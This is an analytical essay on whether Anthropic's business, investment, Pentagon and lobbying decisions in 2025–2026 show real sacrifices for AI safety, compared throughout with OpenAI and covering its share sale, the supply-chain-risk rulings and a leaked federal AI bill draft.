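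Anthropic is not short of cash at present. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counted $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, before the November share sale. That sale brought in a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*) and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The company's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is a poor guide to its health. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) explains that $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge for notes that had risen in value because they could be converted into shares. Over the same six months, the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. In all of 2025, it had an operating loss of more than $8 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark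 IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*).

Parekh writes that OpenAI will probably not list its shares until 2027, so its figures come from announcements and leaks. OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, while Anthropic had about $2.5 billion in the first nine months of that year. In March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion and put its revenue at $2 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue was somewhat lower then, but it averaged almost $4 billion a month in the following quarter. Parekh compares the two to Coke and Pepsi and thinks Anthropic has become Coke, at least for now. Anthropic may not keep that lead, as Mowshowitz thinks it struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter.

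In late 2025, Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, which many commentators thought reckless. OpenAI later gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. That December, Amodei said some unnamed rivals were taking unwise risks with their spending. Less than a year later, Anthropic's own commitments were on a similar scale. The totals aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's included looser plans and Anthropic's are signed agreements. Anthropic's revenue has also grown much faster than almost anyone expected, so its bet may be sound, but like OpenAI's, it depends on continued growth.

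### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its first page that the company is a public benefit corporation. Investors therefore can't claim they were misled if its directors use their discretion to give up some profit.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors not only about competition and regulation, as most companies do, but also that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from one AI catastrophe. Nolan notes that Anthropic also listed a risk to its business from falling short on safety. Many of its staff joined because of the safety mission, and the company may suffer from low morale and resignations if they come to think it isn't living up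 to that mission.

A company writes such warnings partly to protect itself from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of what its managers worry about. Its account of how it expects to make money is more revealing. Mowshowitz reads the core plan in the filing as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Using AI this way is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic treats as a danger threshold in its own safety policy. He also notes that Anthropic describes slowing down as something for the whole industry to do and does not offer to do it alone. He thinks Anthropic used the filing to play down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, so that it would sound as much like a normal business as possible.

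That reading may be slightly harsh, because a company selling shares has to describe its plans in terms that investors can value, and Anthropic announced its six-week training delay soon after the sale. But investors bought at a price that assumes rapid growth, and they had little reason from the filing to expect large sacrifices. If Anthropic made one, they could fairly complain that it had not prepared them.

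Some of the pressure comes from a few companies rather than from the stock market. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of its revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan. All three have also invested in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and compete with it. DiMaggio and Powell would expect an organisation that depends on so few others to become more like them. There is no public evidence that any of them has asked Anthropic to weaken a precaution, but the company would find it hard to refuse a request that all three agreed on.

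### Gulf money, private chats and chips

In July 2025 *WIRED* published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was a "pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money.

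Anthropic became less strict about Gulf investors after 2024. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares that year, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, CNBC reported, although a fund linked to Abu Dhabi bought some of the shares. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025, and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, which had already invested in OpenAI and xAI, joined the one in February 2026.

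Amodei's memo uses the same reasoning as the competitor clauses in the safety frameworks. He would have preferred that no AI company take this money, but he argued that since others were taking it, abstaining would only put Anthropic at a disadvantage. He still opposed building the largest data centres in the Gulf, because a government that physically controls the machines has more power over AI than one that owns a small stake in a company. This distinction is real, and some rivals were planning such data centres, but Anthropic was not about to build one, whereas the money was already on offer.

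It isn't clear that Anthropic needed the Gulf funds' money. They were two investors among many, and the company could probably have filled both rounds without them at a slightly lower price. But Amodei was writing before the company had its 2026 revenue, and he may reasonably have feared that private American investors would run out of patience or money.

The following month Anthropic began asking users of its free and individual paid versions whether it could train its models on their conversations, with permission turned on by default. It had previously not trained on these conversations, with narrow exceptions such as chats that users sent in as feedback. For those who agreed, it also extended storage from 30 days to five years. OpenAI already trained on consumers' chats unless they objected, so Anthropic gave up a privacy difference from its rival in return for useful data.

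Anthropic left business customers out of the change. They provided most of its revenue and would have been much more likely to leave if it had trained on their documents. One would expect the same of an ordinary firm, which protects customers who can easily take large contracts elsewhere. The change has little to do with catastrophic risk either way, unless Anthropic is right that real conversations help it build better safeguards.

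The chip design team, which Calvin also listed, is the least surprising of these choices. Google has designed its own AI chips for more than a decade, Amazon and Meta design theirs, and OpenAI is developing one with the chipmaker Broadcom. A lab that spends tens of billions of dollars on computing can save a great deal by avoiding another company's profit margin. Anthropic, which used to rent almost everything, is also starting to buy chips and equip data centres itself. Tully calls this approach highly capital-intensive. Anthropic spent just $482 million on equipment and other fixed assets in the first half of 2026.

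The founders never promised to avoid any of this, so the chip team doesn't depart from their original commitments. But it does make the company harder to slow down. A lab that rents computing power can let the lease run out, while a lab with its own chip designs and equipment has made a large investment that pays off only if it keeps building bigger models.

### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American users of the free version and the cheapest subscription. It labels the advertisements, keeps them separate from the answers and says they do not affect what ChatGPT writes. In 2024 Altman had called advertising a "last resort". By 2026 OpenAI was spending money to serve hundreds of millions of users who paid nothing.

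That same month Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. It argued that people tell an assistant private things, and that a company paid by advertisers would be tempted to keep users talking or steer them towards a purchase. It promoted the policy in a Super Bowl commercial, which Altman called dishonest because it implied that advertisements would appear inside the answers. The promise still held in June, when MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reported that the company was not building an advertising network. Anthropic could still reverse it, having said only that it would explain its reasons if it did.

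Refusing advertising has probably cost Anthropic very little so far. An analyst at the research firm Emarketer told MediaPost that Claude had a solid base of business users but was "just not competitive" as a consumer product, and a small consumer audience limits how much advertising a company can sell. Within two months of its launch, OpenAI's advertising was bringing in about $100 million a year, less than one percent of what Anthropic now earns. That business will have grown since and could become very large, so keeping the promise may cost Anthropic more in future.

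Businesses that use Claude to write code or answer their own customers would not tolerate advertisements in its output, and a firm that sells mainly to them would have little reason to build an advertising business. Google, which makes most of its money from advertising, said in January 2026 that it had no plans to put advertisements in its Gemini app that year, although it was already showing them beside AI answers in its search engine. So a company can keep advertisements out of its assistant without having been founded over safety fears. Anthropic and OpenAI do differ on advertising, but mostly because they have different customers.

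### Customers controlled from China

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than 50% owned by firms based in China or other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. American labs already blocked users inside China, but the new rule also covered companies such as a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese technology company.

An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so the loss would be perhaps a few percent of revenue. Nobody outside the company has checked this estimate, but it is specific and plausible.

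The rule is stronger evidence of a costly difference than the refusal of advertising, because Anthropic was already selling to these customers, and businesses were its main market. When Anthropic adopted the rule, its rivals had no equivalent rule on ownership. The rule also fits Amodei's long-held position that authoritarian governments should not get the most powerful AI.

Anthropic had commercial reasons too. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Keeping out Chinese-controlled firms makes this kind of copying somewhat harder. The rule was also likely to please officials in Washington, although it did not keep Anthropic out of the dispute that followed a few months later.

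A lab can collect substantial revenue from prohibited uses before it detects them. In the S-1, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue had come from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies, Nolan reports. If that share applies to the first nine months, it amounts to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The estimate covers violations in general, so it does not measure how much revenue came from customers evading the China rule. It does show that Anthropic looked for violations and told investors about them.

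### A gift of shares

Amodei's list of sacrifices included contributing 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund, a stake worth about $75 billion at the price of the November share sale. A company does not need to give away that much to sell software to businesses, and buying goodwill usually costs much less.

The gift takes nothing from Anthropic's revenue and does not slow its work. Anthropic's shareholders pay for it, because each then owns a slightly smaller part of the company. The separate donation-matching programme works similarly. Its $2 billion charge turned what would have been a third-quarter operating profit of about $1.4 billion into a loss, just before the company went public. But no cash left the company, and Anthropic excludes such charges from the adjusted profits it shows investors.

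The gift is less convincing as proof of a distinctive mission because OpenAI also has a charitable shareholder. Its nonprofit foundation held about 26% of the company after its 2025 restructuring. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so that stake is what remained of full control, whereas Anthropic's founders and investors gave up something they already had. In either case, a charity that owns shares becomes richer when the company grows. The gift is good evidence that Anthropic's owners want the public to share in the profits of AI, but much weaker evidence that they would accept smaller profits for the sake of safety.

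### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The dispute with the Pentagon is the closest thing to an experiment among these cases, because the government demanded similar terms from competing labs within a few weeks. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

None of the labs objected to military work as such. Anthropic began supplying Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies in 2024 through Palantir, a data analysis company. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January of that year, and Google abandoned its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. That July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

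Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the new term. Officials also threatened to label Anthropic a military supply chain risk and to use a law meant for wartime production to force it to cooperate.

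Anthropic refused on 26 February. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Its objection to surveillance was one of principle, while its objection to autonomous weapons concerned the current reliability of the technology, which it offered to help improve.

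The government carried out the first of its threats. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Bot Mutiny reports that Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was "a significant supply chain risk", and that three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Because Hegseth relied on two laws, two courts later ruled on the dispute.

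### OpenAI's agreement

Altman announced an agreement with the Pentagon late on 27 February, hours after Trump's order, and said it respected the same two limits. OpenAI said the contract ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for important automated decisions such as a system of "social credit". The models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI engineers with security clearance would stay involved.

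The published wording was looser than this list. It allowed the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes" and barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The limits on surveillance also referred to existing law. OpenAI said the contract applied these laws and policies as they stood at the time, so later changes would not widen what the Pentagon could do.

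That still left lawful uses that many people would call mass surveillance. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of these records into detailed profiles. Anthropic wanted to forbid this even where it was legal. After several days of criticism, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added language against deliberately tracking Americans, including through purchased data. The amendment brought the two labs much closer on surveillance, but they remained further apart on weapons because OpenAI's limit there depended on what government policy already required.

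Altman also said publicly that the Pentagon should not punish Anthropic and should offer every lab the same terms. OpenAI published only parts of the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits were as strong as it described. If they were, the Pentagon was apparently willing to accept them, and its dispute with Anthropic was partly about who would have the final say. If they were weaker, OpenAI gave up more than it admitted.

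### What the refusal cost

The contract was worth at most $200 million, which Anthropic could easily afford to lose. The designation was much more dangerous, because companies that sell to the Pentagon might drop Claude to protect their own contracts. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters. In the S-1, Nolan reports, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

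Anthropic made the claim of billions while suing the government, which gave it a reason to make the damage look large. Its total sales show no obvious harm. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, the first full quarter after the designation. Revenue might have risen faster without the dispute, although the company was short of computing power and may have sold other customers whatever the military's contractors did not buy. The publicity also helped with consumers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the refusal became a national story.

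Anthropic did not know any of this on 26 February. It knew that Hegseth was threatening to use a label normally meant for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries, and it refused anyway. It had an alternative, as OpenAI showed a day later, so the objection that a company deserves little credit for a sacrifice it could not avoid is weak here. Anthropic kept restrictions already in its contracts, so there was no drift. This is the best evidence in its favour on the third test, because outsiders could see both the demand and the punishment.

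The result of the second test is less clear. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms before the deadline, and Google reportedly signed a classified agreement for any lawful government purpose in April. Google wasn't founded over fears of AI, so its decision fits the idea that such a motive makes a difference. But the founders of OpenAI and xAI also cited the dangers of AI, so a safety motive at the founding was evidently not enough to make a lab refuse. Perhaps Anthropic's motive had lasted longer, or perhaps its leaders cared more about these two uses.

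The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI is also not a fair experiment. OpenAI signed after seeing what the government would do to a company that refused. Anthropic already had poor relations with the administration because of its lobbying on AI rules and export controls, and the Pentagon may have offered OpenAI terms that it would not have offered Anthropic. Anthropic's staff would probably have protested loudly if Amodei had given in, so keeping the contract would have had drawbacks too.

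The refused uses also concerned what a government might do with a model that works as intended, whereas the founders mainly feared AI that nobody could control. Anthropic held to its limits on two uses at great risk to its business, but a few days earlier it had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Keeping that promise might eventually have required it to fall behind its rivals, which refusing the Pentagon did not.

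### The rulings

The courts have disagreed about whether the government may punish a lab in this way. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside the designation under one of the two laws and called the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" (AP, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She found that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

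On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails when the military needs it. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority held that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that its motives did not matter. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on regulation, Bot Mutiny reports.

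Every AI developer shapes its models through training, and OpenAI's agreement lets it run its own safeguards on the Pentagon's systems. On the majority's reading, the government could probably use the same law against OpenAI if the two fell out. Judge Karen Henderson similarly wrote in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat itself. CCIA, a technology industry association, calls the precedent troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and expects it to leave contractors less certain of their position.

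On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. If the ruling stands, a lab that sets limits on military use will risk losing far more than the contract, and a lab that depends on rapid growth to pay for its computers will find that risk harder to take.

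## Lobbying and proposals for law

A lab that can't safely slow down alone can still ask for a law that slows everyone. In Gan's model, a binding limit on all the labs did much more good than one lab's restraint. Anthropic's founders promised to push for tough rules even against the company's own interests, so its record on legislation is a fairly direct check on whether it has kept its word. OpenAI is a good comparison because its leaders also asked for regulation early on. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate panel that the government should license the most powerful models. Two months later Amodei told the same panel that such models should have to pass safety tests before release, as cars and aeroplanes do.

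The two companies then had to take positions on actual bills.

| Measure | What it would do | Anthropic | OpenAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Make developers of the largest models prevent catastrophic harm | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| Federal moratorium, 2025 | Bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years | Opposed | Wanted federal law to override state laws | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
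| SB 53, California, 2025 | Make large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Endorsed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Law since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Criticised an early version, welcomed the final one | Welcomed the final version | Governor Hochul signed it after narrowing it |

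### California's first attempt

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would drive engineers out of California and that the federal government should make such rules. That position was consistent with Altman's request to Congress, but Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill.

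In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener, the bill's author, to remove several provisions that it considered outside the "safety core". The most important was broad "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to punish a developer before any harm occurred. Anthropic wanted to limit that power mainly to companies that broke or lied about their safety plans, and to imminent catastrophic risks. Lawmakers accepted many of its amendments. In August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

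Amodei gave his own account in a post of December 2026, which ifeng's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏* (2026) reproduces in Chinese. He says he concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that every large company hated it. Anthropic, with 500 employees, did not count as large. So he spent hours a day for several weeks drafting alternatives and trying to soften the industry's opposition, and he thinks he nearly succeeded. He also says one investor threatened him, mafia-style, to make Anthropic oppose the bill outright, and that AI safety advocates attacked the company from the other side because they misread the politics.

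Amodei has an obvious interest in this version, but the letters support the main part of it. Newsom's veto of the softened bill also makes it unlikely that he would have signed the original. But Anthropic's amendments gained nothing that year, since the large companies still opposed the bill and it failed. The amendments do show that Anthropic was already wary in 2024 of letting a government act before harm occurs, and the same wariness appeared in its federal draft two years later.

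### Whether states could regulate at all

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included the ten-year moratorium. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep it. OpenAI had asked the White House in March to shield companies from state laws if they voluntarily worked with the federal government. Amodei criticized the moratorium in the *New York Times* and proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

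Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that Anthropic had joined "many other AI companies" in opposing the moratorium, but the Amodei statement it covers refers only to "many other organizations". The difference matters because we could learn little about Anthropic from its position if many AI companies had shared it. The largest AI companies supported the moratorium.

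That summer Wiener tried again with SB 53, which asked mainly for disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, saying that it preferred federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington acted. According to KQED, it was the first large AI company to endorse the bill. By then lawmakers had weakened the bill considerably. According to a California Assembly analysis, they had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. (At its 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every twelve minutes.) They had also let developers keep risk assessments of models they use internally from the public and give the state only confidential summaries.

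According to Amodei's post, Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft that became one of the sources for SB 53, and Wiener had to compromise so that a second large company would at least stay neutral. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, though it later praised the law for making room for federal standards. Calvin's group, Encode, was one of the bill's sponsors. In October 2025, Calvin said that OpenAI had subpoenaed his private messages about SB 53 through its lawsuit with Elon Musk. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know who was funding Encode.

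Anthropic's record on New York's RAISE Act is more mixed. When the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. One of its sponsors told TechCrunch that this criticism was wrong because he had written the bill to exclude them. Governor Hochul then rewrote much of it to match SB 53, and Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the result. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass. Anthropic may well have helped at the end, but it was not an early supporter.

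CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest ones had failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice had become law. This supports Amodei's view of what was politically possible. Anthropic still differed from its rivals by supporting the laws it can claim credit for, but the finding also means that those laws required little of it.

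The companies differed more sharply on liability. *WIRED* reported that in April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from some lawsuits over catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. That position could cost Anthropic money, because its revenue would make it a likely target for such lawsuits.

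### Chips for China

Anthropic has asked for tight controls on chip exports for longer than it has asked for binding safety tests. At a company event in September 2025, Amodei said policymakers could help with export controls, basic guardrails, and support for displaced workers, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025). Mowshowitz reports that Amodei now backs three bills. One would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, another would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, and the third would require exporters to be able to verify where their chips are. Altman told reporters in August 2025 his instinct was that chip controls don't work.

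The Trump administration has moved the other way, agreeing in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip. The following month, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, two months after Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. A company concerned only with its suppliers and investors would have kept quiet. But export controls also slow down Chinese labs, which are among Anthropic's cheapest competitors, so the policy Anthropic supports out of conviction also helps it commercially.

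### Money for lobbyists and elections

Anthropic and OpenAI have spent similar amounts on federal lobbying. Anthropic reported $280,000 in 2023, $720,000 in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. OpenAI reported $260,000, $1.76 million and about $3 million in the same years. Meta spent more than $26 million in 2025. These figures don't show which policies the companies lobbied for, and they leave out most of what companies spend on state politics and think tanks.

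Election spending is larger and easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Its early targets included Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups, including one focused on California. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates in both parties who favour AI safeguards. In his December post, Amodei describes such funding as a counterweight to Leading the Future.

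The $20 million donation was small for Anthropic, but it set the company against much of its industry and an administration that wanted fewer state rules. Amodei believes some officials were hostile to the company partly because of its political work, and the dispute with the Pentagon began in the same weeks. If he is right, the lobbying has done Anthropic far more harm than the expense of the donation.

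### From disclosure to the power to block

In June 2026 Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the risks had been too uncertain for detailed rules, which might have produced paperwork and missed the real dangers, but that Mythos had changed this. He now wanted the United States to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He had told the Senate much the same three years earlier, so the years in which he asked only for transparency look like a tactical retreat.

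Anthropic's accompanying legislative proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for "surgical" preemption that would leave states free to regulate whatever the federal law does not cover. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to labs, so that labs could not shop around for a lenient one. It also reports that Anthropic argued Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strict.

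OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that it came out a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week Altman met congressional leaders. Amodei says Anthropic was the first large AI company to support real power to block releases, but being first is a small distinction because both companies published plans in the same month.

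In Congress, the Republican representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to override state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Lori Trahan agreed, and wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had helped to persuade her. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

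### What the leaked draft contained

Anthropic's draft was last edited on 29 September, nearly four months after Obernolte and Trahan's first draft appeared and after the summer's hacking incidents. It ran to 37 pages and was unfinished, with some penalties left blank. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes its main provisions. The draft applied to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and included a revenue test of $500 million. Outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days. A federal court in Washington could suspend a dangerous model for an initial 45 days.

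| Question | Anthropic's public proposals, June | Anthropic's draft, September | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate models? | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves | Evaluators who meet federal standards |
| Who can block a model? | The government, after an outside assessment and with safeguards against abuse | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it | The government, with fewer obstacles |
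| What happens to state safety laws? | Congress overrides them only with rules at least as strict | Congress overrides them, and states cannot suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Congress overrides them, but without that ban on suspensions |

Anthropic presented the draft as its June framework in legal form, but the draft was much weaker on evaluators. It let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, so a lab could still hire someone else after a harsh report. Hashim recounts that Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price. Anthropic had proposed assigning evaluators precisely to prevent this.

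The rules on blocking drew the most anger. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case in court, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model.

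Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He compared the procedure to the emergency orders that courts can issue over dangerous workplaces or chemicals. Mowshowitz objected that those are ordinary dangers, where a court can weigh drawbacks against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent. He noted that even under the workplace law, a court can order an immediate halt before hearing from the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

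Amodei later argued for a role for courts on the grounds that agencies with unlimited power over releases often become lax, because nobody forces them to be disciplined, while agencies that must justify their decisions tend to be more rigorous. This argument has some merit, but it supports judicial review of an agency's decision better than it supports the draft, under which Commerce could not make the decision at all. The FAA, which Amodei uses as a model, requires a manufacturer to prove that an aircraft is safe before selling it, and in 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by its own order. Anthropic's draft would instead have required the government to prove the danger, probably with less information than the company had.

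The thresholds for blocking a model, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, came from California law, as Cimino said. That law, SB 53, uses them to define the risks that a company has to plan for and disclose, while the draft used them to define when the government could intervene. The draft also required the risk to be imminent and to arise from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A company can plan for a danger long before anyone could prove to a judge that it is imminent. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

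The draft would have overridden SB 53, RAISE and a newer Illinois law, SB 315. Anthropic counts all three among its achievements, and Amodei has called the Illinois law the strongest in the country. The draft left child safety, whistleblower laws and ordinary liability to the states. But under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what made a model safe. With the states excluded, only a new act of Congress could therefore have tightened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said a law overriding the states should at least create a federal regime that can evolve.

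Hashim also praised the draft for addressing containment failures and automated AI research, and he thought its provisions on company security improved on the FRONTIER Act. He still considered it a large step backward overall.

### How Anthropic explained it

Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption language, which he called "not precise enough". He said the company had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. But he said some members of Congress had deep reservations about any AI law that did not limit state or federal regulation. He added that the draft left out ideas, such as pacing, that were too new to put into legal language.

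In December, Amodei said much the same but also conceded that the preemption text was too broad and that presenting the draft as an apparently complete bill had been a mistake. He said he had not read the draft himself because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law, whereas he had read every version of SB 1047 closely.

This is plausible, but when the draft leaked, a company spokesperson described its contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A draft can also influence a law without being a serious attempt to pass one. Congressional staff who are short of time and expertise often start from whatever text they have, and Mowshowitz's main worry was that Anthropic had offered lawmakers such a low starting point. What Anthropic advocated in private also differed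 from what it advocated in public on evaluators and preemption, even if nobody intended it, although Amodei insists there is no such difference.

Hashim and Mowshowitz both explain the draft as self-protection. Anthropic had reason to fear the executive branch. The Pentagon had tried to cut it off from military contractors, and after the release of Fable 5 the administration sent an export control directive that led the company to take its most powerful models offline for everyone. That experience would naturally make the company want a judge between itself and the government. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic was more worried about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. Cimino answers that export controls would remain available, which slightly weakens this explanation because the government had just used those powers.

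### A floor under state law

By late November Amodei's position had changed. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei set out five elements that he thinks any federal law should contain:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators inside the labs with the access of an employee
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- a way to pace the frontier as a whole

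He also wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who had called the October draft unacceptable, strongly agreed with both points.

The political climate had shifted in the same direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal bills under consideration at the start of December, none of which would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Amodei's new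 position on preemption therefore no longer went further than the bills in Congress, though his speed limit still went further than two of the three.

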